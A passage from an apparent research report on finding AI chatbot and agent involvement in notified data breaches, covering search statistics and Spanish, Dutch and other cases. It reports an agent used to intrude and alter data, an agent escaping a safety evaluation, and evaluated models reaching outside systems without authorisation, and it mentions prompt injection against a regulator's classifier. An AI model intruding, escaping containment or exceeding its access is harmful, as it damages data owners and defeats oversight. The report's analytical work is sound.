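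Finance also leads in France, with a quarter of the notifications in Forum INCYBER's count. In the UK the health sector reported the most breaches, 3,820 between 2023 and early 2025, according to a summary in SecurityBrief UK's *ICO stories*. These sectors hold sensitive data and have long been regulated, so they may notice and report more of their breaches than a furniture shop does. A breach caused by an agent in a bank is therefore more likely to enter the statistics than one caused by the same agent in the shop.

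Breach notifications can still underrepresent a large sector. Health accounted for only 244 of the 3,824 French notifications between May 2018 and February 2020 (6.4 per cent), and *Description of Data Breaches Notifications in France and Lessons Learned* suggests that health organisations were failing to report breaches they saw purely as cybersecurity problems.

The type of organisation also affects which causes dominate. The Catalan regulator, APDCAT, covers public bodies and private ones that perform public functions. It attributed 58 per cent of the 232 notifications it received in 2025 to human error and 30 per cent to cyberattacks. In the July 2026 figures from Spain's national regulator, private organisations sent 89 per cent of the forms, and 73 per cent of breaches were malicious. A researcher looking for agents that make clerical mistakes might do better with the small Catalan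 collection than with the larger Spanish one.

Organisation size is harder to check because few regulators publish it. The ICO asks only whether an organisation has more than 250 staff, and leaves the answer out of its incident dataset. Large organisations are probably overrepresented because, unlike a two-person accountancy firm that lets an agent run its mailbox, they have privacy staff who know the rules and enough customers to pass the American thresholds.

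Confidentiality breaches made up 94 per cent of the notifications the CNIL received in 2025. The CNIL believes many controllers still don't realise that altered or inaccessible data can also be a breach, so breaches caused by agents that edit or delete data may go unreported.

### Searching the descriptions

A regulator could search for agent cases in 40,000 notifications, roughly a year's worth in the Netherlands, because its staff can read the full descriptions. Outside researchers could use the same method on American breach notification letters or on descriptions obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

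Staff first attach each update to the original notification so that the search covers the latest account of every breach. They keep the earlier versions, along with the supplier names and dates they will need to find duplicates.

Next they search for keywords. A list has to include general terms, the names of products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and vaguer descriptions such as "virtual assistant" or "automated workflow". It also has to suit each language, because the obvious words have other meanings:

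| Language | Useful terms | Misleading matches |
|---|---|---|
| English | AI agent, AI assistant, prompt injection | *agent*: someone who sells houses or insurance |
| Spanish | agente de IA, asistente virtual | *agente de viajes*: travel agent |
| French | agent IA, assistant IA | *agent*: public employee; *Claude*: a first name |
| Dutch | AI-agent, taalmodel | *agent*: police officer |
| German | KI-Agent, Sprachmodell | *Agentur*: agency |
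| Italian | agente IA, modello linguistico | *ai*: "to the" |

A keyword search takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses a sentence like "our supplier's new tool replied to the customer and attached the wrong contract". A language model can read every description for its meaning. Its instructions should define an agent and the possible roles of AI in a breach, and list three answers to choose from: agent shown, agent possible, or no agent shown. For the first two, the model should also copy the passage that supports its answer. A simple program can then check that the passage appears in the notification.

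Breach descriptions contain personal data and business secrets, so the regulator should run the model on computers it controls. A company that reports a prompt injection may also paste the attacker's text into the form, and that text could steer the regulator's model too. The model should therefore have no tools and should output only the classification and the quoted passage.

Finally, people read every notification that the keywords or the model flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the search missed.

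### Forty cases in 40,000

Agent cases are probably rare, and even an accurate search for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 notifications describe a breach that involved an agent. The search catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent involved | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No agent involved | 400 | 39,560 | 39,960 |
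| Total | 436 | 39,564 | 40,000 |

Only 36 of the 436 flagged notifications, about one in twelve, are real agent cases. The search wrongly flags just 1 per cent of notifications that don't involve an agent, but these outnumber agent cases by almost a thousand to one, so the search produces 400 false alarms.

In general, if π is the share of notifications that involve an agent, *s* the share of those that the search catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

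share of flagged notifications that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Lowering the false-alarm rate *f* increases the share of flags that are right far more than raising the detection rate *s* does. A search that caught all 40 cases would still produce 400 false alarms, and 9 per cent of its flags would be right instead of 8. Cutting *f* to 0.1 per cent would leave about 40 false alarms, and almost half the flags would be right.

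The search is still worth doing because it saves reading time. At three to five minutes per notification, people would need 22 to 36 hours to read the 436 flagged ones, compared with 2,000 to 3,300 hours for all 40,000.

If the regulator published the number of flagged notifications without reading them, it would report 436 agent cases, nearly 11 times the true number. Trends would be wrong as well. If real cases doubled to 80 the next year and everything else stayed the same, the search would flag 471 notifications, a rise of only 8 per cent.

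Human readers also make mistakes. For example, they may accept a record as an agent case when its "automated assistant" was an ordinary mail-merge program. If they accept 5 per cent of the false alarms, 20 wrong cases join the 36 right ones, and more than a third of the final list is wrong. Having a second person read all of the roughly 56 accepted cases would take little work and could catch these errors.

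### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 notifications at random, reads them all and finds no agent. The true share could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. If agents were involved in a share *p* of all notifications, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 1,000, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is therefore 0.3 per cent, or 120 agent cases in a collection of 40,000 notifications.

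In the example above, agents were involved in 0.1 per cent of the notifications. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all 40 cases about 37 per cent of the time. A freedom-of-information request could obtain about 300 descriptions within the ICO's 18-hour limit. Even if none of them involved an agent, the upper bound on agents' share of notifications would fall only to 1 per cent.

The rule assumes that readers recognise every agent case in the sample. If controllers mention the agent in only half of the cases that involved one, finding no agent cases in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. The rule also assumes a random sample, so a thousand notifications from one week, or from hospitals alone, can't set a limit for the whole collection.

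The same arithmetic limits what a regulator can learn about the cases a search missed. Reading 1,000 of the 39,564 unflagged notifications will most likely turn up none of the 4 missed cases. But finding none would be consistent with as many as 119 missed cases, so the regulator could conclude only that the total is between 36 and about 155. To rule out more than 40 missed cases, staff would have to read about 3,000 unflagged notifications. They could learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more of the notifications that the model classified with low confidence, as long as they record how likely each one was to be selected.

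Testing the search on known agent cases would give a better idea of its accuracy, but the known cases mostly come from news stories and announcements that describe the agent plainly. A model that finds 90 per cent of those may find far fewer of the cases that are described vaguely.

The ICO's *IC-380151-P4M3* (2025) reports a null result from the UK. It responds to a request asking how often data put into AI chatbots had caused breaches at government departments since January 2022. The ICO searched all the relevant records it held and found no cases. Because this was a full search, the rule of three does not apply. However, the search covered only government departments, older records had already been deleted under the two-year deletion policy, and staff could find only cases where the department had mentioned the chatbot. The request was also about people putting data into chatbots, so the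 result is not evidence about agents that act on data themselves.

### One failure, hundreds of notifications

Monthly breach notifications in Spain rose from 282 in July 2025 to 919 in July 2026. The AEPD attributes much of the recent increase to the thefts of hotel booking details and does not mention AI agents. A failure at a company that supplied agents to many hotels would raise the totals in much the same way.

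The agency does not publish how many of the 919 notifications came from hotels, or how many suppliers were involved. But other fields changed between June and July in the way one would expect from a tourism problem:

| Notifications through the online form | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 477 | 888 |
| New breaches, without updates | 292 | 730 |
| Balearic Islands | 14 | 85 |
| Canary Islands | 15 | 61 |
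| Origin inside a processor | 37 | 127 |
| Phishing | 133 | 388 |
| People affected in other EU countries | 81 | 265 |

New breaches rose more steeply than total notifications, because June's total included more updates to earlier notifications. Notifications from the Balearic Islands increased sixfold, while those from Madrid rose by a quarter, from 147 to 184.

The surge in March had a different source. That month, 451 of the 765 form notifications concerned patients, compared with 21 of 477 in June, so the processor whose incident caused many of the March notifications probably served the health sector. The monthly totals alone might make March and July look like part of the same upward trend.

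The number of notifications one failure produces depends partly on who submits them. In its March report, the AEPD recommended that when an incident at a processor affects the customers of many controllers in the same way, the processor should generally notify on behalf of all of them. If an agent supplier's mistake exposes the data of guests at 300 hotels, the regulator may receive 300 notifications if each hotel reports it, or one if the supplier reports for all of them. Counting notifications would therefore make agents look safer when suppliers follow the agency's advice, even if the failures were the same.

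The Dutch regulator deals with this by counting some attacks separately from the breaches they cause. In 2025 it recorded 136 ransomware attacks, which led to at least 283 notified breaches, or about two per attack. It also recorded 1,742 account takeovers, which led to at least 1,780, barely more than one each. Notifications are sometimes far more concentrated in France, where the CNIL traces 10 per cent of its 2025 total to incidents at eight processors, an average of about 77 notifications per processor.

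Duplicates can also arise after notification. The ICO warns that some reports appear on several rows of its incident dataset because they involve more than one kind of data or person. An American company may send the same letter to attorneys general in ten states, and a hospital's breach can appear in both a state archive and the federal list. The Dutch regulator received many notifications about attacks on hotels and travel companies in 2025 that had victims from all over Europe, so the same supplier's failure could appear in several countries' figures.

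To remove duplicates, researchers need to give every underlying event its own number. Notifications probably belong to the same event if they name the same supplier, have overlapping dates and describe the breach in nearly identical words, because customers often copy the supplier's explanation. The Spanish and French figures omit suppliers' names, so outsiders can only look for suspicious jumps in them.

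Both the number of events and the number of notifications are worth keeping. Suppose the 36 agent cases from the search turn out to be 32 notifications about one fault at a booking-system supplier, plus 4 unrelated breaches. Then 36 is the right figure for how many organisations agents have harmed, but there are only 5 cases from which to learn how agents fail. A statement such as "89 per cent of agent failures involve booking systems" would rest on a single fault.

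### Counts without exposure

Turning a count of failures into a failure rate requires exposure, the amount of agent use behind the count. With invented numbers for two sectors:

| Sector | Agent failures found | Tasks done by agents | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 30 | 60 million | 0.5 |
| Hotels | 6 | 2 million | 3 |

Banks have five times as many failures as hotels, but a hotel's agent is six times as likely as a bank's to fail on a given task. A regulator that had only the failure counts might send its inspectors to the wrong sector.

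The share of breaches that involve agents has the same weakness, because its meaning depends on how much of the work agents do. Suppose agents cause 0.1 per cent of misdirected emails. They misdirect emails at about twice the rate people do if they send 0.05 per cent of all email, but at a far lower rate if they send 5 per cent.

Official statistics offer only rough exposure data. Eurostat surveys European businesses about their use of AI every year, and the US Census Bureau surveys American firms more often. Both surveys can show which sectors use AI more, which helps explain why one sector has more agent cases than another. But a firm that tried a chatbot once and a firm whose agents answer 10,000 emails a day may both count as users. Some surveys also exclude the smallest businesses, while breach records can involve controllers of any size.

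Suppliers have much better data, since many charge by use and keep logs of what their agents do. They could count the emails an agent sent or the customer records it changed, which are the right denominators for rates of misdirected emails and wrongly altered records. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep these figures private, but a regulator investigating a supplier could ask for them.

For now, a single organisation with both an internal breach register and its agents' logs is the most realistic place to calculate a breach rate. Suppose an insurer finds 12 misdirected emails among 400,000 that its agent sent, and 90 among 2 million that its staff sent. The rates are 30 per million for the agent and 45 per million for the staff. The agent's lower rate is evidence that it is more reliable only if both handled similar emails. If the agent sent routine confirmations while staff dealt with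 disputes involving several people, the agent had fewer chances to pick the wrong address.

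## Notified breaches that involved chatbots or agents

Only a handful of published cases link a notified breach to a chatbot or an agent, and most became public because regulators in Spain and the Netherlands wanted to warn other organisations. In the Spanish case, an attacker apparently used an agent to break into a system, and in the Dutch cases, employees gave personal data to chatbots. None involves an organisation's own agent making a mistake, which is the failure breach records would ideally reveal.

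### The Spanish agent case

Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of the AEPD, described the Spanish breach on the agency's blog on 14 September 2026. According to the organisation that notified it, an agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched an application for flaws by itself and found one that let it change personal data and access invoices. The breach therefore affected the integrity and confidentiality of the data.

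The AEPD has so far confirmed only that it received this account. Pérez Bes pointed out that the information came from the affected organisation and that the agency still had to analyse it. The post's opening lines use the conditional "habría sido ejecutado", which in Spanish marks a report the writer does not vouch for. Pérez Bes wrote that one notification cannot establish a statistical trend, but he sees it as a significant sign that AI-supported attacks are no longer just a theoretical risk.

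Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agent used a well-known language model, but that the agency named neither the model nor the organisation. Pérez Bes cautioned that the use of this model does not mean anyone had compromised it or its provider's systems. It is unclear how many people the breach affected, how the agent obtained a working login, and whether the organisation has corrected the altered data.

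The most important information missing for research is how the organisation knew it was dealing with an agent. A victim normally sees requests arriving at its system, which could come from a person, an ordinary attack program or an agent. Their speed may suggest automation, and careless attackers sometimes leave traces of their software. Identifying the language model is harder still, because it usually runs on a computer the victim never sees. The evidence is excellent if the organisation recovered the agent's instructions from its server, but rather poor if it inferred an agent from the pace of the attack.

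The AEPD's description of the case fits two explanations. The attacker may have got around the guardrails of an advanced model, which is what Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse argues the case implies, as quoted in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026). The attacker could also have run a freely downloadable model with weak safeguards or none. The first explanation would be evidence about a provider's protections, and the second about the risks of releasing models for anyone to modify.

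### Attack or overreach?

The best code for the Spanish breach is "attacker's tool", because the AEPD describes a third party using the agent as an instrument to link several stages of an attack. News reports differ on whether anyone directed the agent. Muncaster infers that an attacker used it deliberately, which is closer to the AEPD's account. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes a breach blamed on an agent "acting on its own", and a coder who read only that report would probably choose "outside agent intrudes".

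Even that code depends on what the victim could know. In July 2026, two companies disclosed incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems without criminals directing them. Hugging Face reported a breach by an agent that had escaped from an internal safety evaluation. According to Markovic, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

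If the three organisations had notified a regulator before Anthropic came forward, they could reasonably have blamed an unknown attacker. The AEPD's investigation may settle the point in the Spanish case, for instance if it finds that the agent's operator demanded money or tried to sell the data.

The incidents at Hugging Face and the three organisations are agent failures, as are the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in Australia. However, a company's public disclosure is not a breach notification. These incidents should appear in regulators' files only if the agents reached personal data and the organisations responsible for that data had to report the breach.

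### What "first" means

The Spanish case is the first in which a victim notified the AEPD that an attacker had used an agent to carry out a breach, but it may not be the first such attack in Spain. Markovic cites research by Google's threat intelligence group, which found that attackers are automating their searches for vulnerabilities and their theft of passwords, with less human involvement. Some of their victims have probably reported "unauthorised access" without realising that the attacker had used an agent.

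The AEPD received 518 breach notifications in June 2026. One agent case would be about 0.19 per cent of that total, but the percentage is almost useless for estimating how common such attacks are. Most victims have no reason to investigate whether an intruder used a language model, because they have to fix the same vulnerability either way.

The announcement could change that. Organisations that have read about the Spanish case are more likely to look for signs of an agent after a break-in, and to mention them. If the AEPD receives ten similar notifications in 2027, part of the increase will come from victims looking harder.

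The AEPD's advice may have the same effect. Constantin reports that the agency wants organisations to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, because it does not think a general reference to malware, phishing or unauthorised access is enough. The agency's own breach statistics still use general categories of this kind.

The word "first" in the AEPD's announcement also applies only to attacks, so the agency may already have received notifications about agents that sent files to the wrong person or deleted records.

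### Dutch employees and their chatbots

In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced in *Caution* (2024) that it had recently received several notifications of breaches in which employees had shared personal data with AI chatbots. The organisations involved included a medical practice and a telecoms company.

An employee of the medical practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, contrary to what the practice had agreed. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) identifies the employee as a family doctor's assistant and the tool as a program based on ChatGPT. The data ended up on the servers of the technology company, which could have used the data to train its software. The regulator called this sharing of medical data a major violation of patients' privacy.

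According to Pinsent Masons, an employee at the telecoms company entered a file that included customers' addresses. The published accounts of both cases omit the number of people affected, how the employers found out, and whether the chatbot companies used the data for training. The Dutch regulator confirmed that it had received the notifications and treated the events as data breaches. The AEPD has not confirmed as much about the Spanish account.

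These breaches are especially hard to discover because the chatbot produces the summary the employee wanted and nobody outside notices anything wrong. The employer usually finds out only if the employee mentions it, a colleague sees the screen, or someone checks which websites staff have sent files to.

The municipality of Eindhoven disclosed in December 2025 that employees had uploaded files with personal data to public AI sites, including ChatGPT, and that it had notified the Dutch regulator. The files included documents about young people receiving care and job applicants' CVs. The city examined only 30 days of uploads, so its check does not cover anything staff uploaded earlier. Other councils would quite likely find similar files if they ran the same check.

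### When pasting data is a breach

The Dutch cases were breaches because the companies behind the chatbots could gain unauthorised access to the data. A more reliable model would not have prevented any of them.

Whether pasting personal data into a chatbot counts as a breach can depend on a contract. A doctor's assistant who pastes a medical letter into a public website through a personal account has probably caused a breach. Suppose instead that the practice has licensed the same model, and that the provider acts as its processor and has agreed not to train on the data. The provider's access to the letter is then authorised if the practice has allowed this use and otherwise follows the GDPR.

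Notifications about staff pasting patient data into chatbots could fall as employers buy licensed tools, even if staff paste more data than before. A researcher who saw fewer "AI breaches" might conclude that the models had become safer, when only the contracts had changed.

### Are Dutch chatbot breaches increasing?

Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch regulator saw an increase in breaches caused by chatbots at work. In its 2024 warning, the regulator mentioned "several reports", but neither it nor the law firm gives a number. The firm also says that employers and employees do not always recognise a breach, and it advises companies to include examples involving AI tools in their breach policies and training. A company that follows this advice will probably notify more of these breaches, so such warnings can by themselves increase notifications.

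The regulator's report on 2025 gives no count of breaches that involved AI, and none of its eight types of breach mentions AI. The 2024 figures in the table exclude the 5,407 notifications that followed the attack on AddComm.

| Type of breach in the Netherlands | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 20,567 | 25,189 | +22% |
| Email | 3,578 | 4,245 | +19% |
| Other | 3,476 | 4,074 | +17% |
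| Cyberattack | 1,537 | 2,428 | +58% |
| Data of the wrong customer or in the wrong file | 1,704 | 2,020 | +19% |
| Accidental publication | 612 | 688 | +12% |
| Lost device or paper | 657 | 419 | −36% |
| Access rights set wrongly | 301 | 344 | +14% |
| All types | 32,432 | 39,407 | +22% |

Data pasted into a chatbot would most naturally come under "other". That group grew slightly more slowly than the total, so the figures show no obvious surge in chatbot breaches, but they don't rule one out. If chatbot breaches had risen from 20 to 200, the increase would account for 180 of the 598 additional notifications under "other", and nobody could tell from the figures.

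An agent's own errors would be scattered even more widely across the breach types. A message sent to the wrong address would count under email, a note in the wrong patient's file under the fifth type, and a confidential document posted on a public website under accidental publication.

### Stolen keys to a chat agent

A theft in August 2025 affected many more organisations than the Spanish and Dutch cases. Attackers copied customer records from companies that used Drift, a chat agent that answers visitors on company websites and passes promising ones to sales staff. Drift's owner, Salesloft, had connected it to these companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. The connection used access tokens, which let one program into another without a password.

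Salesloft's investigation traced the theft to an intrusion, between March and June 2025, into the GitHub account where it kept program code. The intruders then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The security companies Cloudflare and Zscaler were among those that publicly disclosed losses.

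The attackers stole the chat agent's keys and used them to access the records directly, without having to trick the agent. They could have done the same with keys belonging to an ordinary contact form. The case therefore belongs under "own agent or its connections exploited", with stolen access as the trigger, and is not an agent failure. It does show how much damage attackers can do with an agent's permissions, which gives companies a reason to limit what an agent's keys can access.

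The duty to notify depended on what each customer had stored. Names and business telephone numbers are personal data in Europe, but losing them may pose so little risk that no notification is necessary. Losing support messages can be more serious because they may contain passwords or descriptions of a customer's problems. Under the American state laws described earlier, the loss of a name and business email address would usually not require notification. Two companies that lost records through the same stolen keys could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to notify.

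These notifications would also be hard to find. A company could truthfully tell its customers that the breach came through "a third-party application connected to Salesforce" without mentioning a chat agent. Searching for the product's name, Drift, helps only partly because "drift" is also an ordinary word in English and Dutch.

A researcher who did find all the notifications from a single theft of keys should count them as one event, because they could otherwise outnumber all the cases in which an agent made a mistake.

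### Missing: agents that err unaided

No organisation in the cases above reported that its own agent had leaked, altered or deleted personal data without an attacker's involvement. The Dutch report on 2025 describes a council that accidentally published objectors' names, but no agent that caused a breach without an attacker. The closest well-known event is the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, in which a fault in ordinary software showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

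This small group of publicised cases is weak evidence that such breaches are rare. The American archives of breach letters, the files of regulators in countries such as Australia and South Korea, and the unpublished descriptions behind the European totals are far larger, and any of them could include breaches caused by agents' own errors.

Regulators also choose which cases to publicise. The Dutch regulator used the medical practice and the telecoms company to warn employers about chatbots, and the AEPD used its case to urge organisations to prepare for faster attacks. A case in which an agent sends one invoice to the wrong guest is less striking, so a regulator could receive dozens of such notifications before publicising one.

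The boundary between breaches from pasted data and breaches from agent errors may also shift as chatbots gain access to office systems. In the 2024 case, the doctor's assistant had to select and enter the patients' data. An agent connected to the practice's records could fetch the data itself when asked to summarize the morning's appointments. If it fetched the wrong patients' files and sent them to an outside service, the agent's mistake would have triggered the breach, although the result might look just like the 2024 case.

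### Experian's 40 per cent

The credit bureau Experian gives a much higher figure, claiming that 40 per cent of the roughly 5,000 breaches it serviced in 2025, or about 2,000, were "AI-powered". By contrast, the AEPD announced its first notified agent attack in September 2026.

Both could be correct, because "AI-powered" can cover far more than attacks by agents. Pérez Bes notes that criminals have long used generative models to write phishing messages, translate fraudulent campaigns, impersonate people and analyse code. The AEPD considers the Spanish case new because an agent linked the stages of the attack.

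Suppose attackers used AI in 40 out of 100 breaches. They used it to write phishing emails in 30, to sort through stolen files in 8, and to carry out the intrusion with an agent in 2. The share of "AI-powered" breaches would be 40 per cent if the term covers any use of AI by attackers, and 2 per cent if it covers only intrusions carried out by an agent. Under either definition, none of the breaches counted would have been caused by an agent failure, because the AI helped the attacker in all 40.

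Even the share of breaches that involved AI in any way would be hard to measure. The Dutch regulator says AI lets criminals write almost flawless phishing messages and adapt them to each recipient. A victim can hardly tell whether a language model or a skilled criminal wrote a convincing email. To identify the emails written with AI, a company that services breaches would need evidence from the attacker's side or a rule for guessing.

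The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded 1,742 account takeovers in 2025, up from 607 the year before, and says that phishing almost always causes them. It warns that AI could push the number higher, but does not attribute any particular share of the increase to AI. Applying Experian's 40 per cent to the 2,428 Dutch breaches from cyberattacks would give about 970 "AI-powered" ones, but nothing in the Dutch statistics supports that number.

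Experian sells services to organisations that have suffered breaches, including help with notifying victims and monitoring their credit, so it benefits when companies worry about a new kind of breach. The 40 per cent figure could still be right, but this is a good reason to ask how Experian defined and measured it. Experian's customers are also not a representative sample, because companies are more likely to hire help when they have thousands of letters to send than when an agent has emailed one file to the wrong person. Even if it was measured carefully, the figure would describe only those customers and could not be applied to breaches in general.

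### The cases coded

The table codes the cases on five of the coding scheme's seven axes. It includes the incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's evaluations, known from the companies' public disclosures, for comparison. A chatbot that only received pasted data held no permissions.

| Case | Role of the AI | Triggering cause | Permissions held | Detection | Evidence of the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
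| Spanish organisation, announced 2026 | Attacker's tool | Human act | None | Unknown | Moderate: the organisation's own account |
| Dutch medical practice, 2024 | Staff paste data | Human act | None | Unknown | Moderate: notification described by the regulator |
| Dutch telecoms company, 2024 | Staff paste data | Human act | None | Unknown | Moderate: notification described by the regulator |
| Municipality of Eindhoven, 2025 | Staff paste data | Human act | None | Controller, through a check of uploads | Moderate: the city's own account |
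| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Own agent or its connections exploited | Stolen access | Read, possibly more | Supplier | Strong: forensic investigation |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Outside agent intrudes | Agent's mistake or overreach | None | Unknown | Moderate: companies' own accounts |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Outside agent intrudes | Fault in settings, followed by the agent's overreach | None | Unknown | Moderate: Anthropic's own account |

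## What investigations and decisions add

Most published accounts of agents and chatbots in notified breaches come from the organisations involved. A regulator that investigates can test such an account by demanding documents, questioning the organisation and comparing its answers with other evidence. But the regulator's decision may appear years later and deal mainly with something other than the cause of the breach.

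### How a breach becomes a decision

According to its *Memoria anual 2025*, Spain's AEPD forwarded 11 of the 2,765 breach notifications it received in 2025 (0.4 per cent) for investigation, choosing severe breaches with signs that the organisation had been careless beforehand or in its response. The AEPD also gives heavy weight to an organisation's refusal to tell the people affected, as apd.cat's *2,765 data breach notifications in 2025* (2026) explains.

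The agency's inspectors can open a preliminary investigation to establish what happened and who was responsible. If they find signs of an infringement, a formal proceeding can follow, in which the organisation defends itself. In 2025, 62 per cent of the AEPD's investigations on all subjects led to a proceeding. At that rate, the 11 notifications would lead to about seven proceedings.

Yet the AEPD's *Principales hitos de 2025* reports 77 sanction or warning proceedings over breaches that year. Most of them must have started some other way, such as from an earlier year's notification or a complaint. The agency received 30,931 complaints on all subjects in 2025 and opened only 14 cases on its own initiative. Teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025* reports that 46 breach cases ended in a sanction or warning.

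Complaints matter for agents because they can lead to decisions about small errors. In one Spanish case, someone complained that documents the bank ING needed to add them to a partner's account had gone missing on the way to the bank. The AEPD found that ING had no measures to trace such deliveries and fined it €2 million. If an agent sent a hotel guest's invoice to a stranger, the guest's complaint could also start a case, even though the breach would hardly stand out among thousands of notifications.

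Without a complaint, a breach involving an agent is unlikely to be investigated. Suppose that 40 of 40,000 notifications a year involve an agent, as in the earlier search example, and that a regulator forwards 0.4 per cent of all notifications for investigation, regardless of cause. It would forward an average of 0.16 agent cases a year, or about one every six years. If the regulator selects for severity, a theft of millions of records through an agent's connections is more likely to be forwarded than this rate suggests, and a misdirected email is less likely.

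Some decisions impose no fine. When certain Spanish public bodies break the law, the AEPD only declares the infringement. It did so with the Carlos III Health Institute after a cyberattack on a supplier exposed data from four clinical research projects. A researcher who searched only for fines would miss that case.

### Old failures in new decisions

The AEPD's investigations took 55 per cent longer on average in 2025 than in 2024, and its formal proceedings took 45 per cent longer. The agency blames more complex cases and a 64 per cent rise in complaints, which it handled with almost the same number of staff.

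Two of the breach decisions in the agency's 2025 report, against the energy company Holaluz and Orange Bank, have file numbers that begin with 2022, apparently the year the agency opened the files. If an agent failure from December 2026 takes as long, the decision will appear in 2029. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times, so the decision will be of little use for judging the agents then on sale. It could still help people who decide what an agent may access, because replacing the model doesn't correct mistakes about access.

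### Evidence that a notification lacks

A ransomware attack on Marktel, a company that handled data for several banks, shows what an investigation can add. The attacker locked servers, took personal data and offered the data for sale. The breach affected 60,170 customers of Orange Bank. The AEPD fined the bank €200,000.

Santander Consumer Finance had also hired Marktel and received a separate fine of €500,000. The AEPD found that the data were not encrypted, that nobody had done the specific risk analysis needed to choose suitable security measures, and that the contract with Marktel was out of date. A notification sent within 72 hours would probably have described the attack, but a controller has little reason to volunteer that its contract was out of date.

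Investigators can also find out who was actually handling the data. In a case related to ING's lost documents, they found that the bank's courier, Dynamic Express, had passed work to two other companies without the bank's authorisation or a contract. For an agent that relies on a similar chain of suppliers, a decision could establish which suppliers had access to a customer's files and whether the customer had agreed to that access.

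An investigation sometimes weakens the case that a harmful breach took place. The AEPD closed a file on the Spanish Bishops' Conference because it could not establish that outsiders had seen personal data published by mistake. Closed files like this one would help researchers remove doubtful cases from their counts.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

The Italian regulator's case against OpenAI is the most detailed example in this report of a decision about a breach at an AI service. The breach came from an ordinary software fault in a chatbot service, not from an action by an agent. Under the coding scheme above, the AI's role would be "no AI" and the trigger would be a fault in other software.

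| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | The bug shows some ChatGPT users other people's data |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI notifies the Irish regulator |
| 30 March 2023 | The Italian regulator temporarily restricts OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Italian regulator opens a formal proceeding |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish regulator recognises OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment |
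| 2 November 2024 | The Italian regulator adopts its decision |
| 21 March 2025 | A court in Rome suspends the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

The regulator, known as the Garante, learned of the bug from the press. Its investigation soon grew to cover the data OpenAI had used to train its models, the information it gave users and its lack of age checks. The decision came 593 days after the bug.

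The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that a user reported the breach at 7.50 am Pacific time, almost seven hours after it began. Until 10 am, some users could see other people's chats and registration data. OpenAI used its logs to identify users who might have been affected, including 440 in Italy.

OpenAI had notified the Irish regulator within 72 hours and says it expected that regulator to pass the news to the Garante. It was about to set up a company in Ireland, and under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country generally deals with that country's regulator. The Garante rejected this defence because the Irish company did not yet exist when the bug occurred. OpenAI should therefore have notified the regulator of every EU country with affected users, including Italy.

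The two sides also disagreed about how high the risk was. OpenAI had emailed everyone who might have been affected, and in its formal charge the Garante treated this as an implicit admission that the risk was high. OpenAI replied that the risk was low and that it had sent the emails voluntarily. The Garante's final finding was based on where OpenAI had sent its notification, so it did not depend on this dispute. Still, a company that reads the charge might hesitate to send a warning the law doesn't require.

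The Italian Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but only €320,000 of that, about 2 per cent, was for failing to notify the breach. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) attributes €9 million of the rest to unlawful processing and €5.68 million to not carrying out measures the Garante had ordered in 2023. Coding the case as "€15 million for a data breach" would overstate the part related to the breach almost fiftyfold.

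### Two explanations of the same bug

*March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a post on OpenAI's website, explains the fault in more technical detail than the later decision does. It traces the fault to a library, which is ready-made code that anyone can use.

ChatGPT's server kept some user information in a temporary store to avoid querying the main database every time. Requests to this store travelled over shared connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. Usually this only caused an error message, but if the leftover answer had the format the server expected, a user could see someone else's data. At 1 am on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused many more cancellations.

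The Garante instead attributes the breach to a configuration problem in the systems that distribute traffic. It writes that errors in the code duplicated some prompts and answers and sent them to other users' queues. The two accounts agree on the nine-hour window and the general result, but they differ on the cause, since OpenAI describes a leftover answer rather than duplicated traffic. OpenAI's account is easier to follow from cause to effect, and it comes from the people who fixed the code. The Garante's account also relies on material from OpenAI, and the Garante mentions no independent examination of the software in its finding on the breach.

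Redactions make the difference harder to resolve. The Garante removed the name or description of whatever supervised the distribution of prompts and answers, a central part of its explanation. It also removed five points from OpenAI's defence on the breach, so readers cannot tell whether those points concerned the technical cause, the risk or the law.

The decision adds facts missing from OpenAI's post, including the time of the first user report, the number of people affected in Italy and the dates on which OpenAI dealt with the Irish regulator. A researcher would need both documents to code the case properly.

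### What the court in Rome decided

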